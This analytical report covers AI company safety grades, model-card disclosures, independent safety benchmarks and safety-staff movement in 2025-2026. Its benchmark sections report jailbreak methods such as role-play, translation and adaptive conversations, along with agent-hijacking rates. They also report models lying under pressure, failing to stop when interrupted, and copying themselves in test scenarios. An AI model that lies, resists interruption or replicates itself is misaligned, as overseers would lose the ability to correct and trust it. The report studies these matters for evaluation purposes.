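The reviewers, most of them academics, then graded each company from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in the domains they knew. They used fixed descriptions of each grade rather than a curve. In risk assessment, for example, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. A company's domain score is the average of its reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

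Without fixed weights, nobody can recompute a score from the evidence. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. The scores have two decimal places, but each domain has at most seven graders, so the gap between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 is too small to be meaningful.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
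|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | July only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | December only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
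| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | Not in July |

The three companies founded in 2023 rank in the last three places, while Anthropic, only two years older, ranks first. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, xAI was fourth, and the five companies below the top three scored within 0.2 points of one another. By July 2026, Meta had moved up, and xAI and DeepSeek had fallen well behind.

Some of this change may come from changes in the method. Between the two editions, two reviewers left and one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Survey responses also matter, because the survey is often the only source on topics such as whistleblower policies. Of Meta and xAI, only Meta answered in July and only xAI answered in December. xAI's grade for governance fell from D to F, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D.

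DeepSeek did not answer the survey either time, so the survey cannot explain its fall. One possible reason is that the institute found no published safety tests for DeepSeek's newer V4, whereas DeepSeek had published tests of R1 in September 2025. The reviewers may also have become stricter.

### What the flagship documents report

For the risk-assessment domain, the institute summarised what each company had published about one flagship model. The table condenses those summaries. "Nothing" means the institute found no mention of the subject in the model's documents.

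| Flagship | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Misalignment | Outside organisations involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Needs strong safeguards; below the threshold for novel weapons | About level with Opus 4.6 | Below threshold | Risk "very low", but higher than before Mythos Preview | 1 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | High, below Critical | Below High | Slightly worse than earlier models; nothing severe found | 5 |
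| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below alert threshold | Reached alert threshold, not the danger level | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold | 3 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Moderate | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | 8 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Scores, no risk level | Scores, no risk level | Nothing | Honesty and flattery scores, no risk level | None named |
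| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None named |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score, as a selling point | Nothing | Nothing | None, by its own account |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None named |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None named |

All four incumbents tested in all four areas and, in nearly every case, reached a conclusion about how dangerous the model was. xAI reported scores in three areas but drew no such conclusion. The other four companies reported almost nothing. Since Alibaba and Z.ai are not newcomers, age is not the only difference between the groups. All four incumbents are American or belong to an American company, while the four companies that reported almost nothing are neither American nor American-owned.

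The differences between the documents are clear in biology. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological capability, the level at which its framework requires strong safeguards before release. Its staff ran seven kinds of test. One used 350 unpublished questions about problems in virology experiments. Another asked three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols that experts had written down. OpenAI gave the same questions to 12 people with doctorates, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Other tests had the model design DNA sequences or pick out proteins that bind to a target, tasks closer to original research than to looking up facts.

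OpenAI had set numerical thresholds for the design and laboratory tests beforehand. GPT-5.5 stayed below the thresholds most relevant to the "Critical" level, although it beat the human baselines on some knowledge tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the US government's CAISI ran their own tests on versions that refused fewer requests, with content filters switched off. OpenAI also offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer all five test questions on biological risk.

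xAI tested Grok 4.1 in five areas: general knowledge, fixing faulty laboratory protocols, understanding scientific papers, genetic cloning, and chemistry with both civil and military uses. So far this resembles what OpenAI did, on a smaller scale. But xAI assigned no risk level and named no score that would have changed its plans, so a reader learns roughly what the model knows and nothing about how the company decided that it could release it.

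The institute found no biology tests from DeepSeek for V4. The model may be capable enough to need them, even though it trails the frontier. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind, which would make it about as capable as the best models of September 2025. In August 2025, xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored well above human experts on some biology tests. CAISI's estimate covers general ability, and V4 may be weaker in biology, but only a test could establish that.

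### What the reviewers faulted in the leaders

The three leading companies each received only a C+ for risk assessment. The institute found no sign that any of the nine companies had paid independent experts to check its safety evaluations. None of the nine had reported an uplift trial for its flagship model. Anthropic had run such trials for Opus 4.6 but dropped them for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had not mentioned one since GPT-5. For Google, the closest equivalent was an earlier trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and measured how much language models helped novices with real laboratory work.

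Outside testing at the leading labs also has limits. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave no tester more than three weeks of continuous access. OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include from outside testers' findings, and testers need its approval to publish results of pre-release tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after its staff were already using the model widely. Meta, by contrast, had finished its outside tests before broad internal use.

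Some of the criticism concerned company leaders' power over safety decisions. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and reviewers could not identify a body at Google DeepMind that could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic's military work, citing a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the model. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to control AI systems more capable than people.

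The newcomers therefore fall short of a standard that the reviewers already consider too low, since a newcomer that copied everything Anthropic publishes would still get a C+.

### How far the grades measure disclosure

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims, and a company with a blank row in the table may have run tests without publishing them. Only Z.ai settled the question for one practice, by stating in the survey that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before release. Answering the survey may have hurt Z.ai more than not responding would have.

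The reviewers also saw outdated evidence about xAI. The risk-assessment sheet describes Grok 4.1, from November 2025, although xAI had published its card for Grok 4.20 in April, eight weeks before the deadline. The newer card's sabotage tests would have improved xAI's row in the table on misalignment, but left it empty on AI research. In the same card, xAI also reported a sharp rise in successful hijacking attacks. The outdated evidence was unfair to xAI, but correcting it would probably not have brought the company close to the leaders.

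The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the index to counter commercial incentives by "creating reputational pressure" on companies. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing measure cooperation with the institute's own projects: whether a company answered its survey, and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. If every indicator in a domain counted equally, these two would make up one-thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points. Google DeepMind leads xAI by 1.36 points, so this bias could change the order of companies with similar scores but could not account for that lead.

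A different way of scoring documents produces a very different result for xAI. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, built software that searched the web for public documents on 50 models. Three language models then voted on whether the documents covered each listed topic in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. Safety evaluations and critical risks such as weapons made up 45% of the score. xAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

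The two results can be reconciled. Mamirov and colleagues gave credit for covering a topic, and xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 covers many topics with figures. They did not assess whether a bad figure would have stopped the release, who had the authority to stop it, or whether staff could report problems safely. The institute's reviewers graded all three, and xAI did badly. Language models may also grade more generously than people. But the comparison suggests that by late 2025 the model card was no longer xAI's main weakness.

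The same researchers read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, from developers of all sizes. More than 90% described the model's architecture, computing needs and benchmark results. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often only superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes them hard to compare even when they contain the same information. Among the 50 scored models, the documents lost 74% of the points available on deceptive behaviour, 62% on invented facts and 58% on child safety. By these standards, DeepSeek's and Mistral's silence is common in the wider field, where long cards like the incumbents' are the exception.

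### Whether better documents go with safer models

If the documents reflected careful work, the models they cover should behave better in tests run by others. The Future of Life Institute collected such tests for its reviewers, so the grades for risk assessment can be compared with the models' behaviour. Meta is missing from the comparison because the institute had no scores for Muse Spark.

| Company | Risk-assessment grade | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | CAIS average (lower is better) | CAIS virology (lower is better) |
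|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 0.96 | 0.86 | 35 | 42 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42 | 84 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | 0.87 | 0.77 | 58 | 99.5 |
| xAI | D- | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47 | 44 |
| Z.ai | F | 0.81 | 0.94 | 55 | 98 |
| Alibaba | F | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60 | 100 |
| Mistral | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69 | 100 |

HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five tests of harmful answers, social bias and excessive refusal. AIR-Bench contains 5,694 requests that break rules drawn from laws and company policies, and the score is the share that the model properly refuses. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) averages six tests, including MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. Another of the six consists of hazardous virology questions, and its score appears to be the percentage the model does not refuse.

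Anthropic and OpenAI do well on nearly every benchmark and Mistral does badly on all of them, which fits their grades. The scores of the companies in between do not fit the grades. Alibaba, with an F for risk assessment, has the best HELM score, and Z.ai, also with an F, has the best AIR-Bench score. Excluding Mistral, the companies with an F do about as well on AIR-Bench as those with a C+. The leaders still have an advantage on the CAIS average, though Google DeepMind does worse than Z.ai and Alibaba.

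The results in the virology column differ most from what the labs' documents would suggest. OpenAI tested biology far more thoroughly than xAI, but GPT-5.5 apparently answered 84% of the hazardous questions, while xAI's Grok 4.3 answered only 44% and DeepSeek V4 refused none. xAI had installed biology filters in 2025, so it had a working safeguard despite its thin documentation. These questions also have legitimate uses, and OpenAI may have chosen to answer more of them.

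Grok 4.3 did badly on other CAIS tests. Attackers could make it misbehave as an agent about 90% of the time, roughly twice the rate for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It lied on 48% of the MASK questions, compared with the 27% that xAI had reported for Grok 4.20. The director of CAIS advises xAI, which is a reason for caution about the centre's choice of tests, but these results are unfavourable to the company.

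The figures also contain mistakes. Gemini's HELM score leaves out a zero on the bias test that probably resulted from a formatting failure. With the zero included, the score would be 0.70. Gemini's AIR-Bench average is lower than all four of the category scores behind it, which is impossible. For several companies, the benchmark results come from a newer model than the one in the risk-assessment sheet. Small differences in the table are therefore not worth interpreting.

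### Differences within one lab

A larger test suggests that a company is often the wrong unit of comparison. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models in 20 areas of risk, from hate speech to instructions for household robots. In most areas they used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to judge whether an answer was harmful. They sent many of the requests both plainly and inside each of five well-known jailbreaks, which typically tell the model to play a character without rules.

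Judging by the published percentages, each of 18 models received about 300 plain requests involving everyday harms such as fraud, self-harm and invasion of privacy. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave one harmful answer (0.33%), while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant the company optimised for long reasoning, gave 35 (11.67%). No other model exceeded 4.33%, so the gap between the two DeepSeek models was larger than the gap between any two of the other 16.

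| Model | Everyday harms, plain request | Everyday harms, with jailbreak | Catastrophic-risk scenarios | Unsafe robot instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0.07% | 12% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 15% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3% | 3.5% | 29% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 33% | 63% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3% | 30% | 43% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 30% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.3% | 18% | 52% | 52% |
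| Kimi K2.5 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 27% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3% | 9.6% | 56% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7% | 45% | 37% | 66% |

All figures are rates of unsafe behaviour. Jailbreaks succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K2 18% of the time, but against its successor, K2.5, only 0.73% of the time. That was the third-lowest rate of the 18 models tested, after two from Anthropic, and lower than that of any Google or Meta model. It was also the best result for any newcomer in these comparisons. Among the incumbents, Google's Flash series improved almost as much between versions 2.5 and 3.

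Tong and colleagues interpret Speciale's weakness as a trade-off, in which pushing a model of a given size towards harder reasoning leaves less room for safety. One pair of models is limited evidence for this, and Kimi K2.5 became safer than K2 without obviously losing ability. A simpler possibility is that DeepSeek gave a specialised variant less safety training.

The models' safety ranking also depends heavily on the kind of risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly perfect on everyday harms but carried out more unsafe robot instructions than any other model. GPT-5.2 was the safest with robots, yet it failed every test of whether it would stop when a person interrupted its task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2% of them. Speciale, the worst on everyday harms, did better than V3.2 in catastrophic-risk scenarios, mainly because it was much less likely to copy itself.

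Some of the measurements look doubtful. On science questions, every model gave supposedly harmful answers to 23% to 30% of requests without a jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 25% to under 2% when a jailbreak was added. The researchers suggest that safeguards may miss ordinary scientific questions, but the judge may have marked harmless science as dangerous. Because the jailbreaks are old and public, developers can train models to recognise them, so a low score is weak evidence of resistance to new attacks.

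The researchers work mainly at institutes in Beijing, but their results favour Anthropic, which is evidence against a national bias. However, one of them, Yi Zeng, also sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel, so the two projects are not fully independent.

### Stronger attacks

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of attacks on fewer models in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*. They tested seven models. Five produce text, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast is the only one from a newcomer. They first gave the five text models standard safety benchmarks, after removing many of the easier questions from three of the benchmarks. They then took 100 harmful requests and disguised each in 30 ways, including code, role-play, translation and long conversations that adapt to the model's replies.

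| Model | Safe on standard benchmarks | Safe answers under attack | Requests that withstood all 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 2% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 4% |

Grok came last by a wide margin on the standard benchmarks but second under attack, ahead of Gemini. Ma and colleagues describe it as last or near last on every measure, which their own figures contradict. The results are consistent with xAI's earlier finding that Grok 4.1 answered fewer harmful requests when they came with a jailbreak. Both findings suggest that Grok responds more to signs of an attack than to the harm in the request.

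Standard benchmarks show less favourable results than xAI's card did. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of harmful requests, but Grok 4.1 Fast gave unsafe answers to 39% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals. The figures are not directly comparable because the models, questions and judges differ, but a gap this wide is a reason to want outside tests as well as a company's own.

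The last column matters most for an attacker who can keep trying, and the incumbents have almost no advantage in it. At least one of the 30 methods worked for 94 of the 100 requests to GPT-5.2. A company that runs its own model can partly compensate by watching for repeated attempts and closing accounts, but it can't do this for copies that others run from released weights. The Future of Life Institute reported that DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had released the weights of their flagships without any protection against tampering. Moonshot also releases its weights.

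Even refusals as good as Kimi K2.5's therefore cannot replace capability tests at these companies. The institute found no such tests from DeepSeek or Mistral for their flagship models.

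## Staff moves and labs founded by former staff, 2024 to 2026

Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, which both now publish dangerous-capability results. Mistral published none for its flagship model, so having founders or staff from a careful lab evidently does not guarantee careful practice. People who change labs may know how to run evaluations and expect a lab to publish the results, but this has little effect if their new employer gives them no budget, computing power or say over releases.

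### How many people move, and where they go

The most recent measurements come from Zeki Data, a British company whose figures appear in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It left out managers, executives and interns, and it probably missed people with little public presence.

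In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for every one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At Google DeepMind it fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios flatter companies that are growing fast, because heavy hiring raises the ratio even if nobody becomes more loyal. A rough correction is

share of staff leaving in a year ≈ annual growth ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

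Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year. Dividing this by its 2025 ratio (1.52 ÷ 21) gives yearly departures of about 7% of the staff it had at the start of the year. OpenAI's staff grew by 97%, and the same calculation (0.97 ÷ 4.7) gives about 21%. These estimates are approximate because the growth rates seem to be averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. They still suggest that few people leave Anthropic, the lab with the most safety practice to pass on.

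Many staff who change jobs move to another leading lab. Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The remaining 40% went to startups, universities and other employers.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, had found a similar pattern a year earlier. At Anthropic, 80% of new employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

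Company size may explain part of those ratios. If a company with 4,000 engineers and a company with 1,000 each lose 2% of their engineers to the other, 80 people move to the smaller company and 20 move to the larger one. That is a ratio of 4 to 1, even if the two companies are equally attractive. It is unclear from Fortune's wording whether SignalFire adjusted for this.

Neither dataset separates safety researchers from other staff, so a move by an engineer who makes chips run faster counts the same as a move by a biologist who designs tests for dangerous knowledge. The data can therefore show where safety practices could have spread, but not whether they did.

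Staff moves were least likely to spread safety practices to labs in China. Fortune (2026) observed that DeepSeek and Moonshot recruit from a different talent pool than OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. That could help explain why the Chinese labs publish so little about dangerous capabilities. But they also work under different laws, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to staff.

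### How many people work on safety

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made what she called "a rough estimate" of safety staffing (Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). According to Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

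Mentat also cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those reports used Olson's definition, DeepMind and Anthropic would have about 170 between them. But Mentat notes that the count has no stated definition of a safety role. Red-teaming, content policy, government relations and research on controlling future AI systems are different jobs, and a company can look much safer or much more negligent depending on which ones are counted.

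Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. By August, he said, only about 16 remained. OpenAI's figure of 200 in 2026 does not show that it rebuilt this group, because most of those people may work on preventing misuse of current products.

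Even a large safety team can lack power within its company. In 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Lawfare quotes him as writing that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as both leaders had left. A safety researcher who joins a startup usually has less bargaining power than Superalignment had with its expert staff, official mandate and public promise.

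### Three labs founded by former OpenAI and DeepMind staff

Several people who left OpenAI and DeepMind started labs of their own, where they could set the rules themselves.

| Lab | Founders | Public model by December 2026 | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Ilya Sutskever (from OpenAI), Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | None known | No launch to document |
| Reflection AI, 2024 | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou (from DeepMind) | Not established | Not established |
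| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Mira Murati (from OpenAI) and others | Inkling, 15 July 2026 | Model card at launch; account of testing on 31 July |

None of the three was on METR's December 2025 list of companies with a published safety framework, though Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines had no model of their own to apply a framework to. Nolan's article confirms who founded Reflection AI, but the lab's releases and safety documents are still unconfirmed, so the lab cannot count as evidence either way.

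Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month after leaving OpenAI. The company has one goal and one planned product, and wants to "scale in peace", according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese news report. In 2025 it raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, with no revenue and no product on sale. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts its total funding at $7 billion. Investors hinted in August 2026 that a first model was close, but SSI does not seem to have launched one by early December.

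SSI has no public model, so there is little evidence of how it will handle a launch. 凤凰网 found that the company had published no research in two years. By contrast, Anthropic, whose founders also came from OpenAI and also put safety first, released its red-teaming data before it had a product. SSI may have good reasons not to publish, since its research could help competitors build more capable models, but outsiders cannot learn from safety work it keeps private.

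Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, released its first model, Inkling, with open weights, as TechNews' *Thinking Machines 首款開放權重模型發表，制衡中國模型擴張* (2026) reported. The lab's launch post, *Inkling* (2026), links to a model card and includes a section on safety. The lab acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, but it was close to the leaders on some tasks. When people compared web apps without knowing which model had built them, Inkling scored 1257, against 1260 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

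Sixteen days after the launch, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explained how the lab had tested Inkling and a smaller version. The lab's own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. They also tried direct requests for harmful content, and paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The paired prompts can reveal excessive refusals as well as dangerous answers.

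Four outside organisations tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the lab's own rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. The lab also trained the model further to find out how much harm it could do at worst. Neither DeepSeek nor Mistral has published such a test of its flagship model.

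Thinking Machines' standard for release was weaker than its testing. The lab asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, and concluded that it probably would not. It reported internal results "in line with other open-weight models", but some of those models, such as GLM-5.2, have very poor safeguards. A careful lab that uses this baseline can therefore justify releasing a model as risky as one already released by the least careful lab. Thinking Machines partly addressed this problem by also asking whether Inkling's easy customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use.

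American law does not explain the testing. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, and the lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens (fragments of text, images, audio and video). By the usual rule of thumb,

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The estimate is about a ninth of California's threshold, so SB 53 would apply only if later reinforcement learning had raised the total about ninefold. It is slightly above the EU's threshold, so European law may have required a risk assessment, though not a public one.

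Thinking Machines is therefore the strongest evidence since Anthropic that people carry safety practices with them to new labs. But it is only one case, and Murati brought authority as well as experience because she runs the company. The lab also bought much of its expertise from outside, which suggests that a well-funded startup can get serious testing without a large safety team of its own if its leaders want it. Fortune reported that several researchers left in January 2026, some of them for OpenAI. The safety work continued, but it is unclear whether any of those researchers had worked on it.

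### xAI's safety staff and the dismissed engineer

xAI also drew founders from established labs, but much less safety practice seems to have come with them. A team of two or three people, if that report is right, would fit xAI's reliance on public benchmarks and its lack of uplift trials. The small team may itself be a result of how little xAI's leaders wanted such tests.

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024, became a manager and worked on post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a finished model behaves. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court in June 2026. According to Mullick (2026), *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, Kim claims in the complaint that he repeatedly warned company leaders about weak safeguards, fearing that Grok could discriminate against people or spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He says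 that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leadership.

The complaint mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left xAI, rather than Musk. Kim accuses Ba of opposing safety measures and retaliating against staff who pushed for them. In October 2026, Kim told a New York City Council hearing that the company had also pressed him to bypass safety features. According to Kang (2026), *xAI Safety*, he testified that his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway.

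xAI and SpaceX had not publicly answered the allegations when Mullick reported on the suit. At the hearing, a SpaceX manager responsible for government relations said that she did not know about the incident, and the council's speaker told reporters that she did not believe her. Kim's claims remain allegations, and he has a financial interest in the case because he is seeking damages.

The public record fits parts of Kim's account but does not confirm it. xAI dropped its numerical capability thresholds in August 2025, the month before he says it fired him, but it published its first substantial model card the same day. Two months after his departure, it published the Grok 4.1 card on launch day, so it could still release safety results without him. If his account is accurate, he lacked the authority to change the product.

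The whistleblower protections in SB 53 took effect more than three months after the dismissal, so Kim relies on older California labour law. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. The centre's ties to both sides of the dispute are another reason to compare its Grok test results with those of other testers.

### Meta's rebuilt lab

Meta is an older company, but in 2025 it rebuilt its AI research around newly hired staff. That summer, according to OODA Loop, Mark Zuckerberg personally offered leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple jobs in a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match the salaries, arguing that doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached.

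The new lab then published a long safety report for its model Muse Spark, and Meta's grade in the Future of Life Institute's index rose. The report covered all four main dangers and rated biological and chemical risk before and after safeguards, whereas Llama 2 came with a brief summary of weapons risks. Outside organisations finished their tests before Meta used the model widely inside the company. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists an updated Muse Spark 1.1 among the releases of July 2026.

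Hiring could explain the improvement, since many of the new researchers came from companies that routinely published long system cards. SB 53 could also explain it, since Meta easily exceeds the law's revenue threshold and Muse Spark may have exceeded its computing threshold. Both changes came between Llama 2 and Muse Spark, so their timing does not show which one led to the improvement.

The report's contents are more helpful. SB 53 does not require a developer to invite outside testers, or to finish its tests before its own staff start using a model, and Meta went further than the law on both points. xAI is subject to the same law and still released its Grok 4.5 model card late, which makes the law an even weaker explanation for Meta's conduct.

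But hiring alone does not explain the difference either, because xAI's founders also came from established labs. Meta's other advantages were money for outside testers, a safety framework published before the hiring drive, and recently appointed leaders. Government pressure in 2026 also went beyond what any statute required. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model. Other large developers could expect similar requests.

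The most plausible explanation is that the law required some kind of report, the new staff knew how to write a good one, and Meta's leaders were willing to fund it. Nobody outside Meta can yet say how much each factor contributed. It would help to know whether the people who designed the Muse Spark tests joined in 2025 or were already at Meta.

### Where safety researchers went in 2026

While Meta was hiring from its rivals, safety staff were leaving some of the leading labs. In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, announced that he was leaving as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) described this as part of a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams. Such a merger could give safety researchers more influence over how the company trains its models, or leave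 them answering to people whose main job is to make models more capable.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August. He argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

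Some researchers stayed at their companies and applied pressure from inside. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic leading a revolt at their own companies. On 8 October, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued against staying in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The next day, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

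The known destinations are mostly outside the newer labs. Benton chose METR, and Kim went to the Center for AI Safety. Leike joined Anthropic in 2024, and several other former OpenAI staff also went there, according to *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026). The next jobs of Heidecke, Coxon and the three dismissed researchers are not known. These cases show no sign of safety researchers moving in large numbers to xAI, Mistral or the Chinese labs, which need them most.

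Benton describes the dilemma behind Bengio's advice. Many of his former colleagues believe that they may take part in enormous harm if they stay, but that less conscientious people will replace them if they leave. The case for leaving is stronger when an outside organisation can use their skills at several companies. For example, FAR.AI and Apollo ran tests for Thinking Machines that few startups could run by themselves. Benton also hopes independent checks will reveal how fast companies are advancing, which the public cannot currently see.

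The case for safety staff staying at their labs is that outside evaluators depend on companies for access, and a lab that has lost its safety staff may be unable to act on what evaluators find. Large departures could also hurt newcomers such as xAI, which borrowed tests developed by staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. If Olson's count is roughly right, even 40 departures would remove more than a tenth of the safety staff at the four companies she counted.

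### How to separate staff from leadership, law and money

Researchers could start by collecting better data on individual careers. They could repeat Zeki's analysis for people who had designed or run safety evaluations, then compare the dates of their moves with what each lab published before and after. If staff matter in their own right, a lab's testing should improve after experienced people arrive and decline after they leave, even when its leaders and legal duties stay the same. OpenAI will offer one such comparison, because the system cards from before Heidecke's departure are public, but the merger of safety with research at the same time would complicate the result.

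Testing how much authority matters requires internal records. Useful records would show who could delay a release, whether anyone ever had, and how much computing power the safety team received compared with what its managers had promised, but companies rarely publish this information. If Kim's case reaches the stage where the parties must exchange documents, those documents could show what xAI's leaders knew about Grok's risks and how they responded to his proposals.

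The thresholds in the new laws allow a different comparison, between labs with similar models and staff where only one passes California's revenue threshold and so has to publish its risk assessments. If the labs above the threshold consistently published more, that would suggest the law was the reason, but if the exempt labs published just as much, as Thinking Machines did in outline, something else would be responsible. There are still too few labs near the thresholds for a statistical test, and some exempt labs may publish early because they expect to grow.

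SSI's first launch could help rule out several explanations for why labs do or don't publish risk assessments. The company has billions of dollars, no urgent need for customers, and a founder who once led a safety team. Without revenue, it would also be exempt from most of the American publication duties. If SSI releases a thorough risk assessment with its first model, neither state law nor competition for customers will be a good explanation. If it releases a frontier model without one, then ample funding and a founder's background in safety were not enough to produce an assessment.
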